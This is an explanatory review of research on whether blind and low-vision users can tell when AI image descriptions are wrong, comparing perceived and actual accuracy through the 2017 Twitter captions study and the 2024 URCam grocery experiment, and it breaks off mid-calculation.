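# Can blind users tell when an AI's description is wrong? Perceived and actual accuracy

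## What is measured, and why a blind user cannot simply check

Blind and low-vision people ("blind users" for short) use phone apps and camera glasses that photograph an object and use an AI model to describe it aloud. The descriptions are usually right, but a person who cannot see the object often has no way to tell which ones are wrong. Researchers have therefore compared how accurate users believe the descriptions are with how accurate they turn out to be when someone checks them.

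A blind user who photographs a box of 200 mg tablets and asks for the dose may be told "100 mg", with no warning that the answer could be wrong. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, give a mix-up of 100 mg and 200 mg as an example of the mistakes made by an app that 20 blind users tried for two weeks in late 2024. They call such errors subtle and hard to notice. A sighted user could check the box, but a blind user may have no other way to read the label, and because 100 mg is an ordinary dose, nothing in the answer reveals the mistake. Be My Eyes, in its help page *Using Be My AI*, tells users not to scan medicines or read dosages with Be My AI.

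### From the photo to the spoken answer

One of the first such apps was Seeing AI, which Microsoft released for the iPhone in 2017. The user picks a channel for each task, such as reading short text or identifying barcodes, banknotes or colours. In its launch announcement, *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*, Microsoft called the Scene channel, which describes a whole photo, "experimental".

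Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind users with sighted volunteers by video, added an AI describer called Be My AI in September 2023. The user takes a picture, and the app sends it to OpenAI, whose model (GPT-4 at launch) writes a description. The text arrives all at once because that suits screen readers, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. The screen reader or the app's own voice then reads the description. The user can tap "Ask more" to ask a question, send another picture or call a volunteer. The launch post, Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023), warned of hallucinations and occasional wrong answers, and offered the volunteers as a way to check results. By March 2026, the app as a whole had more than a million blind users, according to Be My Eyes (2026).

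Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues modelled their research app, VisionPal, on Seeing AI. The app first sends the photo to OpenAI's GPT-4o with an instruction to describe it in one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. It sends each later question with the photo and the whole conversation so far. GPT-4o often gave a confident-sounding answer even when the text in the photo was unreadable.

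Older recognizers did much less. One example is URCam, which Hong and Kacorri built for an experiment in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024). It recognizes 15 grocery products and returns a single product name, or "Don't know" when its confidence is low. Such a system can err only by picking the wrong name from a short list, and a user who is holding a can and hears the name of a bag of crisps knows at once that it is wrong. Vision-language models, which take images and text and compose a reply freely, can make smaller errors, such as one false digit in a long and otherwise true description. Hong and Kacorri suspected that errors would be harder to detect in these longer texts than in bare labels. Commercial apps have nonetheless moved toward longer texts. By December 2023, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android*, Seeing AI had a chat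 for questions about scanned documents and a "more info" button that generates a long description.

Smart glasses have a camera in the frame, and the user speaks instead of tapping. Wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses say "Hey Meta" and ask what is in front of them. In May 2025, Meta added an option for more detailed answers (Meta, 2025), and Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* describes a mode in which the conversation continues without the wake phrase. Kay (2026), in *September Android Drop*, announced a similar feature for phones, in which Google's Gemini assistant describes the live camera view and coaches the user to re-aim the phone. A footnote says that it can make mistakes. Most published experiments on perceived accuracy used models from 2024 or earlier, which are older than the products people now carry.

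### Why checking is hard

According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling by blind makers, blind users cannot independently confirm whether an AI's visual output is accurate, and some of the usual aids make the problem worse. Heatmaps, for instance, are themselves visual, since they explain a model's output by colouring parts of the image.

A blind user can check a description indirectly by feeling the object, running a second app or finding a sighted person. However, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) point out in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* that a second app's reading does not always settle the question. Prior knowledge also helps. One person interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught an error in a measurement task because they knew the subject, although the system had given no sign of doubt. But people mostly ask an app about an object because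 they do not already know the answer.

Many blind users do not check the output at all. Hong and Kacorri asked 12 blind users about each camera app they used regularly, which made 20 pairings of person and app. In nine of the 20, the person never verified the output. One participant said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". In six, the person reported never encountering a misrecognition, though Hong and Kacorri caution that participants may not have perceived every error. Users can report only the errors they notice, so they will tend to underestimate how often an app fails. Even when they notice a mistake, they may not blame the tool. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that blind users often blame their own photograph when a low-stakes description is wrong.

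### Accuracy and completeness

Actual accuracy is how correct a description is, as judged by someone who knows the object or can see the image. Checking is slow and mostly manual. For *TouchScribe* (2026), a study of a system that describes what a user's hands are touching, researchers reviewed 802 descriptions and marked one wrong if it misidentified the object or contained a hallucination, a detail the image gives no evidence for. Describing a chocolate bar as a book was a misidentification. Mentioning a mouse when the user had only rested their hands on the table was a hallucination. GPT-4o's detailed object descriptions were correct 93% of the time, but its readings of text on objects were correct only 68% of the time, so accuracy can vary by task even within one system.

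Whether an answer is judged correct also depends on whether the checker has the photo or the object itself. One VisionPal user asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app reported no visible mould, but a friend standing nearby found some. If the mould was on the side facing away from the camera, a researcher who later scored the answer against the photo would mark it correct, even though it was wrong about the cheese.

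Completeness is whether a description includes what the user needed, which is separate from whether its content is true. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues distinguish the two when scoring answers. A "partially correct" answer leaves something out but contains nothing false, such as one that names only some of the colours of a shirt. A "partially incorrect" answer mixes true and false content, such as cooking instructions with the wrong temperature. A blind user who wanted the cooking time and got none will usually notice and can ask again, though some omissions, such as an unmentioned allergen, are easy to overlook. A wrong cooking time is harder to notice because it sounds just like a right one.

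Blind users can judge whether a description is clear and coherent, but they can't easily judge whether it matches the picture. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided the work accordingly between pairs of professionals who produced spoken descriptions for 433 YouTube videos. The sighted partner watched each video and drafted the script, and the blind partner listened to the description and checked that it was clear and made sense on its own.

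Perceived accuracy is how correct a user believes a description to be. Researchers infer it from the user's ratings, judgments or actions.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to name them

A description is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Description is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
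| **Description is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

If "100 mg" is wrong and the user believes it, the user has missed an error. The detection rate is the number of errors the user caught divided by the total number of wrong descriptions the user heard.

All four cells matter because two users with the same overall score can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. Suppose an app gives 100 descriptions, of which 10 are wrong. One user accepts all 100. Another rejects 20, including all 10 wrong ones. Both have judged 90 descriptions correctly, but the first caught no errors, while the second caught all 10 and raised 10 false alarms.

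Readers of the original papers may find "false positive" confusing, because its meaning depends on what counts as a positive. Hong and Kacorri use "positive" to mean that the user took the label to be correct, so their "false positive" is a wrong label that the user accepts. Their "true negative" is an error the user catches, and their "false negative" is a correct label the user rejects. A researcher who treats the user as an error detector would use "positive" to mean that the user reports an error, and a "false positive" would then be what Hong and Kacorri call a "false negative".

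Some cases don't fit any cell. When an app abstains, as URCam does with "Don't know", the user has nothing to accept or reject. In seven of Hong and Kacorri's trials, the user couldn't decide, and the researchers recorded these as rejections with very low certainty. Recording them as acceptances could have produced a lower detection rate for the same behaviour.

### What studies treat as perceived accuracy

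The easiest measure is an overall trust rating, which asks users how far they trust the tool. It averages over tasks that users judge separately. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind users questioning an AI about images, generally trusted the AI less for locating things than for other tasks. They disagreed about reading text, which one participant trusted it to do and another did not. A single rating would not show these differences, and it could not be compared with the accuracy of a particular description.

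A rating of one answer comes closer. After each use of VisionPal, participants answered the question "How much do you trust the information provided?" on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" trustworthy. But this single rating covered the whole conversation, which could contain as many as seven questions. Participants may also have given the rating after learning whether the information was right. Low scores typically came after users had acted on the information straight away or asked a sighted person, as with the mouldy cheese, so those scores do not show that users could tell from the answer alone that it was wrong.

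Filling in the table directly requires participants to judge whether each description is right or wrong. Hong and Kacorri asked for this judgment after every label, along with how certain the participant was. But being asked makes people more alert to errors. Nobody asks them to judge the label when they identify a can of soup at home, so these tests probably overstate how often people detect errors in everyday use.

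Studies can also measure what the user does, such as swallowing the tablet, eating the cheese or walking to the seat. On a plane, VisionPal gave one user the wrong seat number, which led to confusion during boarding. Actions are the measure closest to actual harm, but they depend on the stakes and the available alternatives as well as on belief. The VisionPal researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based on the AI alone. A participant who followed that instruction and called a pharmacist might still have completely believed "100 mg".

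These measures can diverge within one study. Liu and colleagues mention an AI agent for exploring street imagery whose blind users rated its answers as accurate but said they had difficulty telling whether an answer was correct.

Satisfaction is separate from all of these, though papers often report it alongside trust. It covers effort, speed, tone and usefulness. One VisionPal user said that getting all the information out of the app was like "pulling teeth", a complaint about completeness and effort. Another asked about the buttons above a plane seat and got an inaccurate answer, but still called the technology potentially life-changing because the answer had helped him begin to make sense of the panel. Designs that help users catch errors can also satisfy them less. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowdworkers on a visual task gave their least favourable ratings to the designs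 that most reduced overreliance on the AI.

### Over-trust, calibration and the cost of doubt

Over-trust means believing or relying on descriptions more than their actual accuracy warrants. Relying heavily on an app that reads banknotes correctly 999 times in 1,000 is sensible, but relying just as heavily on an app that misreads every third label is over-trust.

Calibration is the match between how confident users are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated users feel 90% sure, they are right about nine times in ten. A user can be perfectly calibrated and still catch no errors, for example by feeling 90% sure of every description from an app that is right 90% of the time. To catch errors, users must be less confident in the descriptions that are wrong. But Liu and colleagues cite evidence that when blind users thought a recognizer was right, they were almost as certain of its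 wrong outputs as of its right ones.

Doubting a correct description can also harm users. They may throw away good food, or wait for a sighted person to read out a salary letter they would rather have kept private. In a survey that Liu and colleagues cite, some visually impaired respondents said that after an error by a navigation aid, they would put it away without deciding whether it was at fault. A warning that made people reject every description would raise the detection rate to 100%, but it would also make the app useless to them.

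## Wrong captions on tweets: the 2017 study of trust and wording

A system can give a confidence level with each description instead of one blanket warning. Microsoft's captioning software did this in 2016, and in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) examined how blind people responded to it. This was the first close study of whether blind users believe wrong AI descriptions. The researchers chose Twitter because many blind people used it and few of its photos had text descriptions. The captions were single sentences from Microsoft's 2016 image-recognition service, which is much older than the vision-language models in today's apps.

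### Six people and fourteen tweets

The researchers first met with six blind Twitter users, aged 24 to 57, for about an hour each. The participants read their own feeds while thinking aloud. They then opened an account the researchers had filled with 14 tweets, each with a photo and a caption. Six captions were mostly accurate and complete, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. Phrases such as "I'm 98% sure that's…" or "I'm not really sure but I think it's…" indicated the software's confidence. The researchers explained these phrases and told participants that some captions would be wrong.

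One of the wrong captions accompanied a tweet by Hillary Clinton that urged followers to disprove opponents who say "our best days are behind us". The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption, which began "I am not really confident", described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A 56-year-old participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was old. She said the picture suited the message because she had seen people in their 90s do amazing things.

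Another tweet linked to a New York Times article headlined "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?" The photo showed two copies of the statue of David, edited so that one had his arm around the other. The caption, again with a disclaimer, described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man concluded that the picture showed a tennis player and that "maybe she's gay". Another man could not connect the racquet to the headline, but he assumed the article would explain the connection and became more curious to read it.

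In all three cases, the mismatch was a clue that the caption was wrong, but the participant explained it away. This is easy to do because pictures on social media often relate to the text through a joke or an allusion, so an odd pairing is weak evidence of an error. A one-sentence caption also leaves room for readers to imagine an extra detail, such as the skateboarder's age, that makes the caption fit the text. Participants also underestimated how large the errors could be. The man who was curious about the racquet said he would understand if it turned out to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball, but the photo contained no sports equipment.

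Participants heard the disclaimers. One laughed at a caption that read "I think it's a tree but I'm not sure", and another imitated the hesitant wording of a caption about a plate of pasta. A third said the confidence levels were the least useful part of what he had heard, because most people would know a computer had written the captions.

The 56-year-old also described behaviour that didn't match her stated trust. She said she trusted the captions only 50% and would never retweet a photo without first asking her daughter what it showed. But she said she "probably would have just retweeted" the Clinton tweet, thinking it showed a skateboarder. She imagined friends protesting that they had agreed to keep politics out of their feeds. She would have counted as a sceptic on a trust questionnaire. However, this was her account of what she would have done, and its wording suggests that she already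 knew what the photo showed.

MacLeod and colleagues conclude that participants believed many incorrect captions, but they don't report how many each person accepted, so the interviews don't provide a detection rate. Thinking aloud may also have encouraged the stories, because a person who has to talk through a tweet will probably say something about how the picture relates to the text, whether or not they are convinced. One participant, a software developer, did describe using mismatch as a warning sign. When a caption made no sense to him, he said, "Maybe I don't trust it."

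### Four ways to state the same confidence

The researchers ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users in the United States to test whether the pattern held more widely and whether different wording could make people more sceptical. Most participants had lost their sight later in life than the interviewees, and only 21% had been visually impaired since birth. Each participant was warned again that the captions might be wrong, then went through ten tweets in random order.

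Research on medical decisions gave the researchers their idea. People are warier of surgery when they hear the chance of dying than when they hear the matching chance of surviving. A caption's confidence can likewise be worded positively, as the chance that it is right, or negatively, as the chance that it is wrong. Either version can use numbers or words, which makes four combinations, and each participant heard only one of them throughout. A caption with 80% confidence began in one of these ways:

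| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers** | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
| **Words** | "I'm really confident…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong…" |

The researchers picked tweets whose captions ranged from fitting the text well to fitting it very poorly. They also wrote accurate descriptions of the photos, which participants could read at the end.

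| Subject of the tweet | Caption | Confidence | What the photo showed | Fit with the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife in national parks | A bear swimming | 25% | Two otters floating on their backs | Good |
| Feeling like an intruder in one's own kitchen | A cat on a counter | 80% | Three cats on counters | Good |
| "Disrespectful" sandwiches | A close-up of a sandwich | 52% | Two photos of meagre open sandwiches | Good |
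| Summer food for special diets | A plate of food with broccoli | 94% | Pasta with pesto and basil | Good |
| A complaint about not being a Pikachu | A cat on a couch | 99% | A cat on a couch | Medium |
| The psychology of political events | A table with plates of food and Donald Trump | 99% | A laid table with a picture of Trump's head on it | Medium |
| Clinton on "our best days" | A man doing a skateboard trick | 23% | Clinton walking onto a stage | Poor |
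| Italy's treatment of gay people | A person holding a tennis racquet | 10% | Two statues of David | Poor |
| A bank robber who abandoned their pants | A person on a surfboard in a skate park | 5% | The text of a poem about getting dressed | Poor |
| An alligator interrupting a round of golf | A horse on a green field | 98% | An alligator crossing a golf course | Poor |

After each tweet, participants rated on five-point scales how much the caption improved their understanding of the image and of the tweet, and whether it would help other visually impaired people. At the end they rated their trust in the captions as a whole. They also said which images they wanted to know more about and why, and the reasons they could choose included trusting or distrusting the caption. The researchers used those answers as a three-point trust score for each caption.

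### What the wording changed

Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust these captions" was 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the four wordings. Yet six of the ten captions contained something false, judging by the researchers' own descriptions of the photos. This is the study's best evidence of over-trust, although the rating does not show what percentage of captions participants believed. The ten tweets were also picked for their extremes, so they do not represent the software's usual error rate.

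The wording did affect ratings of individual captions. When a caption fitted its tweet poorly, participants trusted it less with negative wording than with positive wording (an average of 1.8 against 2.0 out of 3) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When a caption fitted well, the wording made no significant difference to trust, but negative wording slightly raised the helpfulness rating, from 3.8 to 4.0. MacLeod and colleagues thought designers should want this pattern, so they recommended negative wording.

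The confidence level itself had almost no effect on trust. Captions with a stated confidence of 94% or more received an average trust score of 2.0, and those with 25% or less received 1.96.

Numbers and words produced no significant differences either, and the researchers left that choice to designers. But the comparison was rough, because the verbal versions had only four levels, and captions with 5% and 25% confidence began with the same phrase. The positive and negative phrases also differed in meaning. At the lowest level, the positive version was "I'm only sort of confident", which is generous for a caption with a 5% chance of being right, while the negative version was "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". Some of the extra scepticism may therefore have come from blunter language rather than negative wording. The numerical versions are a cleaner test, because "5% right"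 and "95% wrong" mean the same thing. (The Clinton caption is an exception, with printed figures of 23% right and 67% wrong.) The paper does not report the effect of negative wording for the numerical versions alone.

### A good fit can still be wrong

The researchers wanted people to doubt captions that were likely to be wrong, and they treated poor fit with the tweet as the sign of a likely error. All four poorly fitting captions were wrong, but so were two of the four that fitted well. A bear is a likely subject for a national park photo, so nothing in the tweet could reveal that the animals were otters. Broccoli was just as believable in a post about special diets. Misread medicine doses are plausible errors of the same kind. Negative wording did not significantly reduce trust in the four well-fitting captions, and it made them seem more helpful as a group.

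The experiment also could not show whether negative wording causes false alarms, because it included no correct captions that sounded wrong. All four poorly fitting captions were incorrect. A correct caption for the bank robber tweet would have said that the picture contained a poem, which sounds almost as strange as a surfboard. A user who had learned to doubt odd captions might well have rejected it.

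The horse raises a different problem, because rewording a confidence score can't correct it. At 98% confidence, the negatively framed phrase was "There's no way I'm wrong about this." Scores this misleading were probably unusual. *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes the Microsoft captioning system behind CaptionBot, which produced confidence phrases like those in the interviews. The researchers trained its confidence model on 2,500 captions that people had rated for quality, then tested it on Instagram photos. Captions that judges called excellent had a mean confidence of 0.59, and those they called bad had a mean of 0.26. Mean confidence over all the photos was about 0.35, close to the 31.5% of captions that judges found excellent or good. Better captions therefore tended to get higher scores, but scores varied widely within each group (the standard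 deviations were around 0.2), and a listener couldn't tell which ones were misleading.

The horse may also matter to the main result. MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording both for captions with low confidence and for those that fit poorly. Both sets contain the skateboard, the racquet and the surfboard. The fourth tweet is the horse in the poorly fitting set and the bear in the low-confidence set. The paper reports a significant effect on trust only for the poorly fitting set. In the low-confidence set, negative wording significantly increased only people's satisfaction with the amount of detail. Because the finding on trust depends on which fourth tweet is included, it needs repeating with many more tweets.

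### How large the effect is

Wording had a small effect on trust, with an effect size *r* of 0.17 (zero means no effect). The paper's statistics imply that a rating of a poorly fitting caption from someone who heard positive wording will show more trust than one from someone who heard negative wording about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even that result may rest on less evidence than it seems. In the researchers' test, *r* is Z divided by the square root of the number of observations. Z was 3.37, which together with *r* implies about 400 observations, or 100 people times four tweets. The test therefore treated four ratings from one person as if they came from four people. But someone who trusts one caption will tend to trust the next, and each person heard only one wording. If the correlation between a person's ratings were 0.5, a rough correction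 would raise the p-value for trust from below 0.01 to about 0.03, and the gain in helpfulness for well-fitting captions would no longer be significant. The researchers also ran dozens of comparisons and mention no correction for this, so a few of the findings are likely due to chance.

No group heard captions without a statement of confidence, so the experiment can show that negative wording produced more doubt than positive wording, but not that it produced more doubt than a plain caption would have. The difference might be due only to the positive wording reassuring people.

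### Helpfulness as a stand-in for belief

Unlike Hong and Kacorri's study seven years later, this experiment never asked participants whether a caption was right or wrong, so it did not measure how often they detected wrong captions. The trust score came from their reasons for wanting more information, so someone who distrusted a caption but had no interest in the tweet could have given the lack of interest as the reason. For much of the analysis, the researchers relied on helpfulness, assuming that people find a caption useful partly because they believe it.

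Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017), in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, provide a partial check on that assumption. They took 85 tweets from the same collection and asked crowdworkers, most of them presumably sighted, whether visually impaired people would find each caption helpful. The workers answered once without seeing the photo and again after seeing it. Their average rating of the automatic captions fell from 2.91 to 1.85 out of 5. For captions that people had corrected, it rose slightly, from 3.63 to 3.74. Belief therefore affects helpfulness ratings, since they dropped when raters discovered the errors. But other things affect them too, because a user can be certain that a photo shows a cat on a couch and still find the caption useless.

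Salisbury and colleagues also looked at whether talking to a sighted person corrects the false impression left by a wrong caption. Workers who could not see the photo questioned someone who could, then wrote their own description of it. The researchers concluded that a wrong caption could mislead people too much for the conversation to correct. Their ratings only weakly support this. Raters who had seen the photo gave descriptions nearly the same score whether the writer had started from an automatic caption (3.64) or from nothing (3.65). However, ratings fell further once raters saw the photo if the writer had started from an automatic caption, by 0.28 points compared with 0.05. When seven blind people did the same task starting from automatic captions, ratings fell by 0.03.

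*AI and Accessibility* (2019) cites evidence that blind people over-trusted an image captioning system "even when the output made little sense", which is a fair summary of the interviews. But it also says that wrong output harmed blind users' understanding in a way that human help could not correct, which goes well beyond what the study's seven blind participants showed.

### When there is no score to put into words

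The 2017 advice would be hard to follow in today's apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, point out that the companies behind many vision-language models don't give developers access to confidence scores. Descriptions are also much longer now, and a listener who hears a warning about a whole paragraph can't tell whether to doubt the chart type or one number in the chart.

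Blind users still listen for hedges when judging descriptions, which can mislead them. Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions from 2024 and 2025 models. When participants heard only one description of an image, they flagged 24 claims, five of them because the language sounded tentative. However, one participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Their results also suggest that the choice between numbers and words matters to users, even though it made no measurable difference to trust in the 2017 study. When participants ranked four ways of showing how far several models agreed, they ranked percentages higher on average than verbal labels, which four of them called ambiguous. Chen and colleagues suggest that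 a softer or questioning voice could also convey doubt.

Blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) disagreed about whether they wanted confidence ratings. One, whose app had described a cat as a rattlesnake, thought "10% rattlesnake" would have been more informative. Another wanted document-reading tools to announce an accuracy figure, so they would know when to ask a person to read the page instead. A third saw no way to calculate such a figure, because the AI would be "relying on its own measurements" with no original to compare against.

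Asking a model to state its own confidence does not solve the problem. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which 13 freely available models often answered without signalling any uncertainty. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to identify dishes in 100 food photos and give its confidence each time. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% however much Ferdous degraded the photos. With very dark versions, it chose the right dish from four options only 22% of the time, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. The probabilities the model computed for each word of its answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better, except with those very dark photos. An app could turn these probabilities into a spoken warning,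 but only if its developer had access to them.

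## Identifying groceries with an error-prone app: the 2024 home experiment

Hong and Kacorri trained the model in URCam, their grocery recognizer, so they had access to its scores and used them to decide when the app should answer "Don't know". They studied how blind people experience and handle recognition errors, and in one part of the study they counted how many wrong answers people noticed, which the tweet study had not done. Twelve people used the app in their own homes and judged every label they heard.

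### Fifteen products on a table

The participants were 32 to 70 years old. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind, a category that includes people with a fair amount of sight. The researchers delivered an iPhone 8 with the app, a laptop for a video call, and smart glasses with a camera that let the researchers watch each session from the participant's point of view.

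They also delivered 15 products. Four were canned drinks (Coca-Cola, Diet Coke and two LaCroix sparkling waters, apricot and mango). Three were snacks (Cheetos, Fritos and Lay's), two were herbs (dill and oregano) and two were coffees (caramel and roast). The rest were baking soda, chewy bars, chicken broth and diced tomatoes. The experimenter went through the whole list before the task began.

In each trial, the participant picked a product at random, photographed it and listened to the app's label. They then told the experimenter whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were, from "very certain" to "very uncertain". Each participant went through all 15 products twice, in a different order the second time, for a total of 30 trials. The researchers later compared the photos with the app's answers. This gave them a firmer standard of actual accuracy than most studies of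 descriptions have, because a product label such as "Diet Coke" is either right or wrong.

### What "Don't know" filters out

URCam runs on InceptionV3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Hong and Kacorri adapted it with 3,375 photos, 225 of each product, that nine blind people had taken for an earlier study. Given a new photo, the model divides a total score of 1 among the 15 product names. The highest score is the model's confidence. Entropy, the negative sum of each score multiplied by its logarithm, measures how widely the scores are spread. It is zero when one name has the whole score and, with natural logarithms, reaches about 2.7 when all 15 names share the score equally.

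The app answers "Don't know" if entropy is above 2.0 or confidence is below 0.4. A blurred photo that could show almost anything will usually fail one of these tests. Suppose instead that the model gives Coca-Cola 0.55 and Diet Coke 0.45. Confidence is above 0.4 and entropy is only 0.69, or 0.99 in base 2 (the paper doesn't state which logarithm it uses), so the user hears "Coca-Cola" with no hint that Diet Coke was almost as likely. The rule therefore lets through confusion between two similar products, which a person holding the can is least able to notice. The app could have named both candidates, but *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how photo quality affects product descriptions, notes that most platforms offer neither confidence rates nor a choice of likely descriptions.

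The app answered "Don't know" in an average of 8.2 of each person's 30 trials, and 216 times in all. The participant then had to take more photos until the app gave a name. Just over half the time, they turned the product to show a different side, which is sensible when the label may be facing away from the camera. They changed nothing in only ten cases. So participants dealt well with failures that the app reported, but it gave no warning when it named the wrong product.

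### About half the errors

URCam's labels were right 76% of the time, and each participant heard an average of 7.33 wrong ones. Participants detected an average of 49% of these errors. This estimate is rough because the study had only 12 participants and few errors per person. Detection rates varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

The averages for the four outcomes, and the totals they imply for all 12 people, were:

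| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Label was right** | 21.83 per person (262 in all) | 0.83 per person (10 in all) |
| **Label was wrong** | 3.67 per person (44 in all) | 3.17 per person (38 in all) |

The caught and missed errors in the table add up to 6.84 per person, or 82 across the 12 people, six fewer than the 88 reported (7.33 per person). The correct labels total 272, as expected. The certainty ratings are also six short, covering 354 of the 360 trials. Six wrong labels therefore seem to have no recorded judgment, and the paper does not explain why.

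The table gives a detection rate of 38 out of 82, or 0.46, slightly below the published 0.49. The missing six may contribute to the difference, but pooling all the errors also gives more weight to people who heard more of them, while averaging the 12 individual rates weights everyone equally. If one person hears two wrong labels and catches both, and another hears 12 and catches three, their average rate is 63%, but their pooled rate is five out of 14, or 36%.

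The detection rate also includes the seven undecided trials, which the researchers counted as rejections. If all seven involved wrong labels, participants positively identified 31 of the 82 errors, or 38%.

Participants did not get better at detecting errors with practice. Their detection rate was 0.51 in the first round and 0.46 in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they judged labels faster, taking 4.2 seconds on average instead of 6.8. They also became less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different name the second time. One woman said this left her "uncertain about trusting what it was telling me". Her doubt was reasonable, since two names for one product can mean that at least one is wrong, but she could not tell which from the contradiction alone. The published procedure includes no step for telling participants the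 right answers, so they had little to learn from in the second round.

### Certain, quick and wrong

Participants were certain or very certain 90% of the time when they accepted a correct label and 84% of the time when they accepted a wrong one. They were less confident when they rejected a label. They were certain or very certain in 76% of rejections when the label was wrong and 40% when it was right.

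Labels that participants accepted with hesitation were only a little more likely to be wrong than those they accepted with confidence. Based on these percentages and the totals in the table, participants accepted about 273 labels with confidence, and about 37 of those (one in seven) were wrong. They accepted about 33 with hesitation, and about seven of those (one in five) were wrong.

Participants decided in 3.9 seconds on average when they felt very certain, and in around eight seconds at every other level of certainty. Those who missed an error would therefore often have felt that the decision was easy.

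Afterwards, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors had been difficult to identify, three of them strongly, although the group had missed about half. Three others strongly agreed. People who accept an error within four seconds have no mistake to remember, which may explain these answers. Asking users whether mistakes are easy to spot is therefore a poor way to measure how many they spot.

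### What a hand can tell

Participants held the product in their hands, unlike readers of a tweet or listeners to a scene description. Touch is good evidence of what kind of thing an object is. According to *Cognitive and Tactile Factors Affecting Human Haptic Performance in Later Life*, healthy adults can identify common objects by touch in two or three seconds with almost 100% accuracy. They begin with a quick general grasp, then choose more specific hand movements to investigate particular properties. Leo, Gori and Sciutti (2022), in *Early blindness modulates haptic object recognition*, report mixed evidence on whether people blind from birth recognize objects by touch faster or more accurately than sighted people.

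One totally blind man in the grocery experiment found it easy to tell when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. In such cases the app's answer doesn't match the item's shape, texture, weight or the way its contents move.

None of this helps much in telling Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. The cans have the same size and shape, and the drinks behave alike when shaken. Cans weighed for a physics demonstration at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were about 384 grams for regular Coke and 370 grams for Diet Coke, which contains far less sweetener. That is a difference of less than 4%. *Finger Posture and Finger Load are Perceived Independently* reports that people who lifted a weight with each index finger had a just-noticeable difference of 8.2% at 100 grams and 9.3% at 250 grams. By that standard, the difference between the cans is too small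 to rely on.

A person judging a can's weight by hand may do better than the finger experiment implies. *The origins of money*, which discusses how Bronze Age traders might have judged metal by hand, explains that people have no fixed threshold for telling weights apart, and that both practice and jiggling the object improve their judgments. Contact with the object may also help. In *The size-weight illusion comes along with improved weight discrimination*, Wolf and Drewing (2020) had ten blindfolded sighted students compare cans of equal size weighing around 200 grams. The students noticed smaller differences when they gripped the can than when they lifted it by a string.

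But comparing weights requires both cans, and a person at a fridge may have only one. Cans of the same drink also vary in weight. When the UCSB demonstrator put a 12-pack of regular Coke in a tank of water, where a can should sink if it weighs more than about 380 grams, roughly half the cans floated. The two flavours of LaCroix presumably don't differ enough in weight to tell apart this way.

Eleven of the 15 products belonged to a group of similar items, so the set was likely to produce errors that touch could not reveal. Hong and Kacorri attribute the low detection rate to these look-alikes (or feel-alikes), and *It's trained by non-disabled people* offers the same explanation. This is plausible, but the paper on the experiment does not report which products the app confused or which of those confusions people caught. Participants may have caught nearly every error between different kinds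 of product and hardly any within a kind, or the difference may have been much smaller. The same 12 people would probably have caught far more than half of the errors if the 15 products had been unmistakably different.

### Poor evidence or too much trust

A low detection rate can mean that people had little evidence that a label was wrong, or that they had some evidence but accepted the label anyway. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory as applicable whenever someone has to tell two types of stimulus apart, such as lies and truths or faulty and non-faulty goods.

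Under the theory, each label arouses some degree of suspicion in the listener, who rejects any label whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong labels arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more errors and also produces more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the listener needs better evidence, which reduces the overlap.

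Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong labels and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance from the threshold to the neutral point midway between those averages. Both come from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct labels that the user rejects. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

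- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

With the averages from the grocery experiment, the calculation runs as follows:

- Detection rate: 3.17 ÷ (3.17 + 3.67) = 0.46, and z(0.46) is about −0.09.
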